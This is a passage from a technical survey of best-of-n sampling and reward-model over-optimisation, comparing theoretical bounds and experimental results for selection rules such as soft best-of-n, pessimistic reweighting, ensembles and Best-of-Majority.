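Dividing by t and setting t = √(2K)/σ, which minimizes the right-hand side, gives a gain of at most σ√(2K). The best possible reweighting achieves this gain on normal scores, shifting them by √(2 × KL) standard deviations.

The number of comparisons, M, limits the gain from selection because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and about 2pM of those are candidates for a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected gold reward is μ. Comparisons can't reveal the exact gold reward of every compared answer, but even if they did, the best choice would only be the maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which on average is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

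A simple rule comes close to the combined limit. It takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which uses up the M comparisons and reveals the answers' full order. For each prompt, it draws e^K of the candidates in this group at random and returns the highest-ranked one. This is best-of-n on a ranked list, and when K and M are large, its gain is about σ√(2 × min(K, ln(p√(2M)))). That is at least 71% of the upper limit, because the logarithm of √M is half that of M. Noisy Bradley-Terry labels don't change this for large M, as long as the rule ranks answers by the share of comparisons they won.

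### From the KL budget to n

The researchers advise letting the KL divergence K grow in proportion to ln(pM), because extra divergence stops helping once K passes that logarithm. Best-of-n has a divergence of about ln n − 1, so n should grow as a power of M. The two bounds put that power between ½ and 1. With ten times as many comparisons, n could increase by a factor of about 3 to 10.

The theory barely constrains n, though. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the upper bound stops rising at a divergence of 7.6 nats, which best-of-n reaches at n ≈ 5,400. The simple rule stops improving at 1.5 nats, or n ≈ 11. Developers also have no obvious way to measure p, which is a stylised quantity.

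The gain grows much more slowly than n. Increasing the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. If p is 1, doubling the gain requires raising M to roughly its fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion.

### Testing the law with a 70-billion-parameter judge

To test the dependence on M, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, for both the labels and the gold rewards. They took 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and formed 300 pairs of answers to each. The smaller training sets have fewer prompts with 300 pairs each, so the smallest set, with 600 comparisons, covers only two prompts. The proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

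For each trained proxy they ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They also tried exponential reweighting in place of best-of-n. Then they fitted the formula a + b × f(M) to ten values of M, with four choices of f. Four of the settings gave these values of R², the share of variation that the formula accounts for:

| Proxy | Labels | Selection | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
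|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Clean | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Clean | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten settings, R² for √(ln M) ranged from 0.95 to 0.99. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, so returns to extra labels diminish steeply. The evidence for √(ln M) over ln M is weaker. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, ln M fits about as well, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. The researchers' significance tests favour √(ln M) for the two larger proxies trained on clean labels.

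The two formulas are hard to tell apart on this range of data. If both curves are scaled to agree at 600 and at 300,000 comparisons, they differ in between by at most 4% of the total rise. Distinguishing them would take far more data. With 300 million comparisons, the rise from 600 comparisons would be 1.85 times the rise seen in the experiment under one formula and 2.11 times under the other.

The experiment is a limited test of the theory for two reasons. First, the fits cover how high the gold reward gets, not the n at which it peaks, so only the theory supports the advice to let n grow as a power of M. Second, every test answer was new. In the theory, comparisons give no information about answers outside the compared pairs, so selecting among new answers would gain nothing. Selection with real reward models does help, because they infer quality from the text. Perhaps an "answer" in the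 theory should be read as a type of answer, such as "correct but padded", which can recur across prompts. The variety of prompts may then matter as much as the number of comparisons, but this experiment can't separate their effects because the two grew together.

The theory doesn't reproduce over-optimisation either. Its ideal proxy scores each answer by its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so an answer the comparisons provide no information about gets the average score, μ. The average proxy reward of the selected answers then equals their average gold reward, and with more selection the gain levels off instead of falling. A Bradley-Terry network isn't constrained to give unfamiliar answers average scores.

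The gold rewards weren't normally distributed on the four prompts the researchers examined, where low scores had the longer tail. The formula still fit, but the judge is a model, and nobody has repeated the experiment with human judges.

### Optimisation without a limit

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a similar but more extreme case, where a very capable agent maximises a proxy without limit. They ask how many bits of information about the true reward the proxy must contain for the outcome to be safe. Their lower bound is the number of bits needed per good outcome, divided by the highest chance that the agent can bring about any particular outcome. They divide by this chance because a good outcome may turn out to be unattainable, so the proxy must in effect include many alternatives. If the chance is one in a million and each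 good outcome needs two bits, the proxy needs at least two million bits. A pairwise label carries at most one bit, so this means at least two million comparisons.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however few bits are available, optimising some proxy with some limited amount of pressure beats the best policy chosen with no information. The theorem does not give the size of the improvement.

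Best-of-n is less dangerous than the setting they model. In their model, maximising a useless proxy is catastrophic because the agent can reach strange outcomes far worse than anything ordinary behaviour would produce. Best-of-n with a useless score just returns a random answer from the base policy.

### What errors of a given size allow

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, start from a finished reward model, without considering its training data. They measure its accuracy by ε², the mean squared difference between proxy and gold reward over the base policy's answers. Bradley-Terry scores have an arbitrary offset, so ε is meaningful only after the scores are rescaled to match the gold reward as closely as possible. In what follows, both rewards lie between 0 and 1.

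The second factor is coverage, which is measured against a comparison policy that one would like to match. The coverage measure, C, is the average, over the comparison policy's answers, of each answer's probability under the comparison policy divided by its probability under the base policy. C is large when the base policy rarely gives those answers. For example, if the base policy is right 10% of the time, and the comparison policy gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the base policy, then C is 10.

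Regret is the comparison policy's average gold reward minus that of the rule in use. For best-of-n with n large enough relative to C, Huang and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, it is at most

C × ln(1/ε) / n + ε√n

The first term accounts for drawing too few answers. It shrinks as n grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain an answer as good as the comparison policy's. The second term accounts for errors in the reward model. Best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the answers it returns is at most nε², and the average error is at most ε√n.

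Leaving out constants and the logarithm, the sum C/n + ε√n is smallest where its derivative, −C/n² + ε/(2√n), is zero. This happens at

n = (2C/ε)^(2/3)

For C = 10, this gives the figures below, which are only indicative because of the missing constants:

| Typical error ε | Best n | Bound on the regret of best-of-n | √C × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 34 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| 0.03 | 76 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
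| 0.01 | 159 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 737 | 0.04 | 0.003 |

Reducing ε tenfold raises the best n by a factor of 4.6 and lowers the bound by the same factor. Increasing C tenfold also raises the best n by a factor of 4.6, so the best n is larger for prompts where good answers are rare. When ε is 0.1, the bound guarantees almost nothing at any n, since the regret can't exceed 1. When ε is 0.01, the second term alone reaches 1 at n = 10,000.

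### Is best-of-n the best use of a reward model?

The last column of the table shows the best that any selection rule could guarantee. Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection rule there is some case in which its regret is at least a quarter of √C × ε.

To see where this floor comes from, suppose one kind of answer makes up 0.1% of the base policy's output and its gold reward is 0.3 higher than its proxy reward. All other scores are exact. The mean squared error is 0.001 × 0.3² = 0.00009, so ε is just under 0.01. A comparison policy that gives this kind of answer 10% of the time has C ≈ 11, and its gold reward includes about 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 that the proxy reward leaves out. A rule that uses only proxy scores has no basis for favouring these answers, so its regret is about 0.03, which is √C × ε.

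Best-of-n can fall well short of this standard. For any n, Huang and colleagues construct a case in which C stays small, up to logarithmic factors, yet the regret is of order ε^(2/3). For ε = 0.01 that is about 0.05, whereas a better rule could reach about 0.01. Raising n makes finding a good answer more likely but also increases exposure to the reward model's errors, and no single value of n balances the two well.

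This conclusion applies to average coverage, and it changes if the ratio of probabilities is at most C∞ for every answer. Best-of-n then needs only about C∞ × ln(1/ε) draws, and its regret is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Tasks with right and wrong answers meet this condition when the comparison policy is the base policy restricted to correct answers, because the ratio is then the same for every correct answer, which makes C and C∞ equal.

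The advice on n is also quite different here. If the base policy is right 5% of the time, C∞ is 20, and n should be about 46 for ε = 0.1 and 92 for ε = 0.01. Cutting the error tenfold only doubles n, but a problem that the base policy gets right a tenth as often needs ten times as many draws. So for mathematics and programming, n should depend more on the problem's difficulty than on the reward model's quality.

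### A rule that distrusts high scores

Huang and colleagues also designed a rule, InferenceTimePessimism, that reaches the floor. In best-of-n, n controls both how many answers are drawn and how far the output may move from the base policy. InferenceTimePessimism uses a separate setting, β, for the second.

The rule aims to multiply the probability of each answer by

max(0, (score − λ)/β)

where λ is set so that these multipliers average 1 over the base policy's answers. This is the best trade-off between a high proxy reward and a penalty on the chi-squared divergence (χ²), which averages the squared change in relative probability. Under a KL penalty the multiplier grows exponentially with the score. Here it grows only in a straight line, so an answer with a wildly inflated score gets much less of an advantage.

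In practice the rule draws a pool of answers and computes λ from their scores. It then goes through the answers one by one, accepting each with probability proportional to its multiplier, and returns the first it accepts.

If the base policy produces only the five summaries from the opening section, with proxy rewards of 7.1, 7.6, 5.2, 3.5 and 9.4, then for β = 1, λ is 6.37. The multipliers are 0.73 for A, 1.23 for B, 3.03 for E and zero for the other two. The target distribution therefore assigns E, the long and wrong summary, a probability of 61%, and the average gold reward is 4.1. Best-of-5 always returns E, which has a gold reward of 2. For β = 4, E's share drops to 34% and the average gold reward rises to 5.1, slightly above that of a random pick.

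With β = ε/√C, the regret is of order √C × ε, which matches the floor. This takes about √C/ε draws, or roughly 300 for C = 10 and ε = 0.01, compared with 159 for the best n in the table. For a fixed β, the guarantee holds however large the pool gets. But the best β depends on C and ε, which a developer usually doesn't know, so the developer has to search for a good β instead of a good n.

The experiments covered mathematics and chemistry questions, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, accuracy changed as follows relative to the base policy's own:

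| Base policy | Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Phi-3-Mini | ARMO-RM | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Mistral-7B | OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | GEMMA-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% |
| Mistral-7B | ARMO-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% |

The pessimistic rule prevented the damage from OASST, a weak reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. With ARMO-RM, the strongest of the four reward models on this benchmark, the same rule reduced Mistral-7B's improvement by about ten percentage points. On a GSM8K problem that the researchers plotted, ARMO-RM gave its highest scores to correct answers, so a large pool did not harm best-of-n.

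The comparison also favours the pessimistic rule, because the researchers chose the best β for it but left n at 8,192. They report that best-of-n performs about as well when n is well chosen. They attribute this to the tasks all having right or wrong answers, a case where their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal. A small trial on open-ended prompts was too noisy to show whether either rule was better.

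### Counting wins instead of reward

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, presented at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026, reaches a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n by redefining success as a high win rate against the base policy, judged by gold reward. It accordingly measures the reward model's accuracy by pairwise error, which is one minus the pairwise accuracy against the true order, with ties counted as half. Unlike ε, pairwise error doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

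Leaving out logarithms, the regret in win rate is at most of order

n × pairwise error + a coverage term that shrinks with n

The first term again arises because best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely. If the reward model misjudges 1% of random pairs, it can misjudge at most n% of pairs made up of a selected answer and a random one. A matching lower bound shows that, for win rate, no other rule can do better in the worst case than best-of-n with the right n by more than a logarithmic factor.

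Measuring success by win rate instead of average reward is the assumption that reverses the answer. The cases where best-of-n fails on average reward involve rare answers with unusually large rewards. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a gold reward of 1 and all the others have rewards between 0 and 0.01. A rule that always returns the best of the ordinary answers loses 99% of the available reward, but it still wins about 99.9% of comparisons with the base policy.

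Whether win rate or average reward is the better standard depends on the use. Win rate is a natural objective for chat, because preference labels record wins and public leaderboards report win rates. But it counts a clumsy sentence and a dangerous medical error as one loss each. Where some mistakes are much worse than others, average reward is closer to what matters, and the result of Huang and colleagues still applies. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* also proves that a small pairwise error can't guarantee a small loss of average reward.

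Even under the new objective, best-of-n gets worse when n is too large. The proposed remedy is to draw any number of answers and return a random one from the top 1/m by score, for a fixed m. With m = 16 and 1,600 answers, the rule picks at random from the top 100. Its error term is m times the pairwise error, however many answers are drawn. The rule is much simpler than InferenceTimePessimism, which can do far worse on win rate. It still requires choosing m, though, and the researchers expect best-of-n to remain the usual method where a decline at large n isn't a concern.

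The guarantees also cover win rates against another model, such as GPT-4, but the error term then grows by a factor of L. L is the largest ratio, over all answers, of the other model's probability of giving an answer to the base policy's. For page-long answers, L could be extremely large. The researchers leave open whether the factor is necessary.

### How strict the guarantees are

The pairwise version is the easiest to compare with figures that developers have. A win rate can't be wrong by more than 1, so the guarantee is uninformative once n times the pairwise error reaches 1. This happens at n = 4 for an accuracy of 75%, n = 20 for 95% and n = 100 for 99%. Yet WebGPT's reward model, whose accuracy was surely below 99%, still picked better answers at n = 64.

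The guarantee is this strict because it must hold even in the worst case, where the reward model's mistakes all involve its top-scoring answers, like summary E in the opening example. But under the normal-noise model, extra samples always help. An accuracy of 75% can therefore mean a limit of about four draws or no limit, depending on how the errors are arranged.

### How fast n should grow

Each approach gives a rate at which the best n grows as the reward model improves. To compare the rates, suppose that ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, as estimation errors do in simple statistical models, and that the pairwise error shrinks in proportion to ε, as it does under the normal-noise model when the noise is small. For the pairwise bound, if the coverage term also falls as 1/n, which holds if C is finite, the best n is proportional to one over the square root of the pairwise error.

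| Source | Measure of accuracy | Best n with ten times the comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* | Number of comparisons | 3.2 to 10 times as large |
| Huang and colleagues, average coverage | Mean squared error | 2.2 times as large |
| *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* | Pairwise error | 1.8 times as large |

In all three rates, n grows no faster than the amount of data. The rates differ because the first is based on the best possible use of the comparisons, while the other two are based on the worst reward model with a given error. This is also why the first implies a plateau when n is too large, while the others allow for a decline. The error of real reward models probably falls more slowly than 1/√M, which would lower the last two rates further.

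The disagreement among the three rates makes little difference to the gold reward. Suppose a developer has measured that n = 100 works best, and then trains a new reward model on ten times as many comparisons. The three rates suggest a new n between about 180 and 1,000. Under the law that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n, the gold reward is so flat around its peak that choosing 180 when 1,000 is best, or the reverse, loses less than 4% of the gain. Finding the first n is harder and requires gold rewards for some of the selected answers.

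## Selection rules that limit over-optimisation

Drawing fewer answers is the simplest protection against an imperfect reward model. Researchers have also changed the selection rule to reduce the harm from drawing many. Some rules use the same scores but favour high-scoring answers less strongly than best-of-n, which always picks the top one. Others also use information the score leaves out, such as how unusual an answer is or how many other samples reach the same result.

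### Drawing from the pool instead of taking the top answer

Soft best-of-n, the subject of *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), samples n answers and then picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n, and as T grows very large, all n answers become equally likely.

The four summaries from the opening section show what the temperature does:

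| Answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Best-of-4 | T = 1 | T = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.1 | 8 | 0% | 35% | 32% |
| B | 7.6 | 7 | 100% | 58% | 36% |
| C | 5.2 | 5 | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| D | 3.5 | 3 | 0% | 1% | 13% |
| Average gold reward | | | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.4 |

At T = 1 the soft rule does slightly better than best-of-4, because it often returns A, which scores just below B. At T = 4 it returns too many weak answers. If D is replaced with E, the long and wrong summary that scores 9.4, best-of-4 returns E every time, for a gold reward of 2. The soft rule returns E 78% of the time at T = 1 and 39% at T = 4, which raises the average gold reward to 3.2 and 5.0 respectively. The higher temperature helps with the second pool but hurts with the first, and nobody knows in advance which kind of pool a prompt will produce.

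With a fixed temperature T, selection pressure levels off as the pool grows, because the output distribution approaches the exponentially reweighted policy described earlier, with weights of exp(score/T). For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between that policy and the actual output distribution is at most sinh²(1/(2T))/n. This bound guarantees a divergence below 0.1 nats with 14 answers at T = 0.5 and with about 55,000 at T = 0.1.

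The effect of a given temperature T depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving T. The arbitrary offset that Bradley-Terry training leaves on each prompt cancels out. To remove the dependence on scale, theorists often replace each score with its quantile among the base policy's answers. As n grows, soft best-of-n on quantiles makes no answer more than about 1/T times as likely as it is under the base policy. With T = 0.05 and a huge pool, it returns almost the same mixture of answers as plain best-of-20 but needs far more samples. Softening on this scale therefore mostly undoes part of the selection that the extra samples would have applied.

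### When smoothing lowers regret

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive upper bounds on regret for both rules, with proxy and gold rewards expressed as quantiles. As n grows, the bound for best-of-n depends on the largest error that the reward model makes on any answer. The bound for soft best-of-n depends on a gentler measure,

T × ln(average of exp(error²/T))

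which lies between the mean squared error, its value at a high temperature, and the largest squared error, its value as T approaches zero. Suppose the reward model misjudges one answer in 1,000 by 0.9 and is exact on the rest. The largest squared error is 0.81. At T = 0.2 the gentler measure is only 0.011.

Smoothing also adds a term to the bound, T × ln C, where C is one divided by the probability that the base policy gives a best answer. Smoothing therefore lowers the bound when a few answers are badly overrated and the base policy finds good answers fairly often. If the proxy ranks every answer correctly, smoothing only makes the selection worse.

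These bounds explain the direction of the effect but don't determine which temperature to use. Both also multiply the error by terms that grow with √C. For a page-long text, the probability of the single best answer is so small that both bounds far exceed 1, the largest possible regret.

In the experiment, a one-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model answered prompts designed to provoke harmful output, and a language model judged how harmless the selected answers were. With Beaver, the weaker of two reward models, best-of-n got worse at large n (up to 256) and smoothing reduced the decline, but all the scores stayed between about 0.48 and 0.52. With the stronger ArmoRM, scores rose from around 0.5 to more than 0.8.

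### Tuning the rule on gold scores

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study how the average gold reward changes as a single setting, such as n or 1/T, increases. Their theorem has two main conditions, both of which best-of-n meets. Raising the setting must steadily shift probability towards higher scores, and the effect of a small increase on an answer's log-probability must grow with the answer's score. The theorem states that the average gold reward then either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, for any bounded, non-negative gold reward.

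The accuracy of best-of-n can change direction more than once as n grows. Suppose answers between the 90th and 99th percentiles of proxy reward are right, those between the 99th and 99.99th are wrong, those above the 99.99th are right, and those below the 90th are wrong. Best-of-n is then right 71% of the time at n = 25, 6% at n = 500 and 95% at n = 30,000. Best-of-n is guaranteed to have at most one turning point if the average gold reward, plotted against the proxy quantile, turns at most once. This is plausible for many reward models, but a developer would have to check it.

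Khalaf and colleagues use the single peak to choose the setting. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of answers with both proxy and gold scores, converts the proxy scores to quantiles u, and estimates the gold reward g(u) at each quantile. For best-of-n it then solves

∫ g(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The left-hand side is the slope of the average gold reward as n increases. Take g(u) = u − u⁹⁹/2, which rises until the 96th percentile and then drops to 0.5 at the very top. The solution is n ≈ 15. Best-of-15 has an average gold reward of 0.87, compared with 0.50 for a single draw and 0.54 for best-of-1,000.

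For soft best-of-n, the algorithm searches for the temperature at which gold reward and proxy quantile are uncorrelated among the returned answers. At that temperature, favouring higher-scoring answers more strongly no longer raises gold reward.

HedgeTune saves computation, but it doesn't reduce the need for gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest collecting them once, from a language-model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. The choice of answers to score also matters, because only about ten of 1,000 random answers lie in the top 1% of proxy reward, and those ten largely determine whether n = 100 or n = 300 is better.

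The researchers tested the method on a mock reward model that was exact except on its top-scoring answers, where they reversed the order. With only the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at the best temperature gained 10% more gold reward than best-of-n with the same pool, for pools of about 50 answers or more. They then trained proxies with 44 million parameters on labels from a larger reward model, in some runs with 25% of the labels flipped. In the runs where best-of-n over-optimised, tuned soft best-of-n reached the peak of the best-of-n reward curve and stayed there as the pool grew. Tuning the temperature therefore makes a large pool safe, but a developer who can find the best temperature could use the same gold scores to find the best n for ordinary best-of-n and draw fewer answers.

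The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which sets n to one plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution. On quantile scores, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score. It has only one setting, but it can over-optimise just as best-of-n does.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A softer draw lowers the odds of every high-scoring answer, including the ones that deserve their scores. The method in *From Curiosity to Caution* tries to lower only the scores that the reward model has little basis for. It relies on a small network, the predictor, that learns to reproduce the reward model's internal state:

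1. The base policy answers the training problems of a benchmark. Nobody has to label the answers.
2. The frozen reward model reads each answer, and the method records the state of one of its hidden layers.
3. The predictor reads the same answers and learns to match those recorded states, with the squared distance as its loss.
4. At selection time, the squared distance for each new answer becomes a penalty, which the rule subtracts from the proxy reward before choosing the highest total.

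The predictor is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, so a large prediction error indicates an atypical answer. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, where the same kind of error serves as a bonus for exploring new situations.

The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B as the base policy and OASST, a weak reward model, with up to 512 answers per problem. The predictor learned only from GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics and BIG-Bench Hard mixed reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

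| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised the peak by about three points and removed most of the fall after it. The paper describes the penalised curve as rising throughout, but its figures include a drop of 1.5 points. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer gave the best results.

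Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final number in a fixed format, and in one of the paper's examples the penalty moved an answer without that format from first place to 996th out of 1,000. That answer was also wrong. But many BIG-Bench Hard tasks are multiple-choice, so 1.7% accuracy is far worse than guessing. This suggests that many of the reward model's picks failed because the grader could not parse them. A simple format check might have produced some of the same gain.

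The predictor's training target and size both affected accuracy. When the predictor learned to match a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, accuracy at n = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. Larger predictors matched the hidden states more closely but led to worse selections, apparently because they could also reproduce the states of unfamiliar answers. Accuracy was less sensitive to the weight of the penalty. At n = 512, it was 80% to 81% when the penalty made up 60% or 80% of the combined score, and 72.5% when the penalty made up 20%.

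The penalty can't catch a mistake that is common in the base policy's output, because such an answer looks familiar. It also lowers the score of an excellent answer that takes an unusual approach. The paper criticises the χ²-regularised pessimistic rule for being too conservative, but the most conservative version it tested of its own method performed best on new kinds of problems.

### Combining several reward models

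If different reward models overrate different answers, comparing their scores should expose some of the errors. Coste and colleagues trained five copies of a reward model on the same pairs, varying only the starting values of the scalar head and the order of the data. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

In an invented example, three reward models score summary B at 7.6, 7.4 and 7.2, and the long, wrong summary E at 9.4, 5.0 and 8.5. E has the higher mean, 7.6 to 7.4, but B has the higher minimum, 7.2 to 5.0. Subtracting half the variance from each mean gives 7.4 for B and 5.8 for E, so this rule also selects B. The minimum and the variance penalty work here because one of the three models gave E a low score.

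With clean labels, all three versions improved the final gold reward by about 30% over the average single reward model at n = 12,500. With a quarter of the labels flipped, the improvement reached about 75%. The mean still over-optimised with noisy labels, but gold reward did not decline under the minimum or the variance penalty. The benefit persisted when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters instead of 44 million, so it adds to the gain from using a larger reward model.

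Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human labels. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each five times, which produced 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models in each set had almost identical accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest size, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers from the same 16 candidates more than half the time.

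Reward models that shared a pretraining run were more alike and tended to overrate the responses that the others scored highly. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining therefore worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single reward models. Neither kind of ensemble eliminated over-optimisation. In one example, every member gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question.

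Averaging can't remove errors that all the members share. A reward model whose noise has the same variance as the gold reward has a pairwise accuracy of 75% under the normal-noise model. If five such models err independently, averaging them cuts the noise variance to a fifth and raises accuracy to 87%. If half of the noise variance is common to all five, accuracy rises only to 79%, and adding more members can't raise it above about 80%. The minimum and the variance penalty don't help with shared errors either, because they act on disagreement between members.

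This probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which adds no consistent preference to the training data, whereas labels from people who like long answers bias every member of the ensemble towards length. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) states the point as a theorem: an ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that is optimal for the biased average reward.

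Each Bradley-Terry model has its own arbitrary offset for each prompt. These offsets cancel when responses to the same prompt are compared by their mean score across models, but they distort the minimum and the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines language models and reward models in one ensemble and tunes their weights on a small set of answers with gold scores, so that unreliable members count for less. The calibrated ensemble kept improving with more samples and did better than best-of-n with various single reward models. The paper also finds that the correlation between the members' errors is a key factor.

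### Keeping answers that recur

In mathematics, many of the sampled solutions reach the same final answer, but best-of-n does not take this agreement into account. Majority voting returns the most common answer and uses no other information. It fails when the base policy produces one particular wrong answer more often than the correct one.

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, combine the two. Their rule groups equivalent answers, discards every group whose share of the samples falls below a threshold, and returns the highest-scoring answer among those left. (It can also return several answers and count as successful if one is right, but returning one makes it comparable with best-of-n.)

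The threshold helps because a reward model with a small average error can't be badly wrong about a common answer. If an answer has probability p and the reward model misjudges it by e, that answer alone contributes p × e² to the mean squared error ε². So e is at most ε/√p. With ε = 0.01, the error on an answer that makes up 1% of the base policy's output can't exceed 0.1. For an answer that appears once in 100,000 draws, the limit is above 3, so it doesn't constrain the error when rewards range from 0 to 1.

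Let C be one divided by the probability of the right answer. Di and colleagues set the threshold at three quarters of that probability. They prove that if the number of draws is proportional to C, up to a logarithmic factor, regret is at most of order √C × ε, plus the reward model's error on the right answer. No rule can do better in the worst case, and drawing more answers doesn't weaken the guarantee. Best-of-n can match this rate only if n is close to C, because its worst-case regret grows with √n.

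The guarantee assumes that exactly one answer is best and that a program can tell when two answers match. The experiments grouped final answers by mathematical equivalence. No two essays are equivalent in this sense, so the rule doesn't apply to open-ended writing without a way to group similar texts.

With Qwen3 4B as the base policy, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics reward model and 500 samples per problem, the results on MATH-500 were:

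| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 83.6% |
| Majority voting | 86.4% |
| Best-of-Majority, threshold 0.5% | 86.8% |
| Best-of-Majority, threshold 1.5% | 87.4% |

Most of Best-of-Majority's improvement over best-of-n comes from counting answers. The reward model adds between 0.4 and 1.0 percentage points to majority voting, or two to five problems out of 500. On AIME24, a set of competition problems, best-of-n's accuracy tended to fall as the pool grew from 100 to 2,000 samples, while Best-of-Majority's held roughly steady and was higher from 200 samples onwards.

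The filter tends to discard correct answers on hard problems, where large pools are most useful. With 500 samples and a threshold of 0.5%, an answer has to appear at least three times to be kept. If the base policy finds the right answer once in 1,000 draws, the filter will almost always discard it.

### Adapting to the shape of the scores

The stopping rule described earlier uses the distribution of scores to decide when to stop drawing. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, use it to decide how boldly to select. They scale the scores s to lie between 0 and 1 and give each answer in the pool a weight of

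(1 + (α − 1) × s/T)^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, the weight approaches exp(s/T), as in soft best-of-n. At α = 2, the weight is linear in s, as in the χ²-regularised rule, so very high scores have less influence.

The rule sets α separately for each prompt. It measures how far each of the top answers falls short of the maximum score of 1, and compares these gaps with the gap of the next answer down. With 16 answers, it uses the top four and calculates κ, the average of ln(fifth answer's gap/answer's gap) across them. It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀). With κ₀ = 0.1, if the top four gaps are 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.08 and the fifth is 0.10, κ is 0.93 and α is 1.90, which is cautious. If the top four gaps are 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 and 0.58 and the fifth is 0.60, κ is 0.11 and α is 1.53.

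Hsu and colleagues call the first kind of prompt heavy-tailed, meaning that many answers score near the maximum. In most of statistics, and in the work on catastrophic Goodhart, the term instead refers to rare values far above the rest. Hsu and colleagues find that when many answers score near the maximum, exponential weights at a low temperature magnify the reward model's errors much more than linear weights do. When high scores are rare, linear weights are too weak to pick them out.

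The tests covered three base policies, four reward models and three benchmarks with checkable answers, with up to 1,024 answers per prompt. As the number of answers grew, performance typically rose and then fell under best-of-n and soft best-of-n. It levelled off early under the cautious rule. Best-of-Tails performed better than the cautious rule at its best and avoided the decline. A test on general instructions, with a larger reward model as the gold reward, showed the same pattern.

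The cautious rule may look weaker here than it needs to. In the formula as printed, linear weights can make an answer at most 1/m times as likely, where m is the average scaled score, so if m is 0.5, the best answer's probability can at most double. The rule Huang and colleagues designed subtracts a threshold from the scores before weighting them, so it can favour high-scoring answers much more strongly.

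Best-of-Tails uses only proxy rewards, so it can't detect whether the top answers deserve their scores. Two reward models with the same score distribution lead to the same α, even if only one of them scores its top answers correctly. The estimate also depends on the scale. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural maximum, and stretching the top of the scale changes α without changing the order of the answers. Hsu and colleagues add that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 answers and can be wrong when the scores form several clusters.

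### Costs and behaviour compared

Most of these rules have a setting to tune, ideally by checking the results against gold labels. An ensemble that takes the mean or the minimum of its models' scores needs no tuning.

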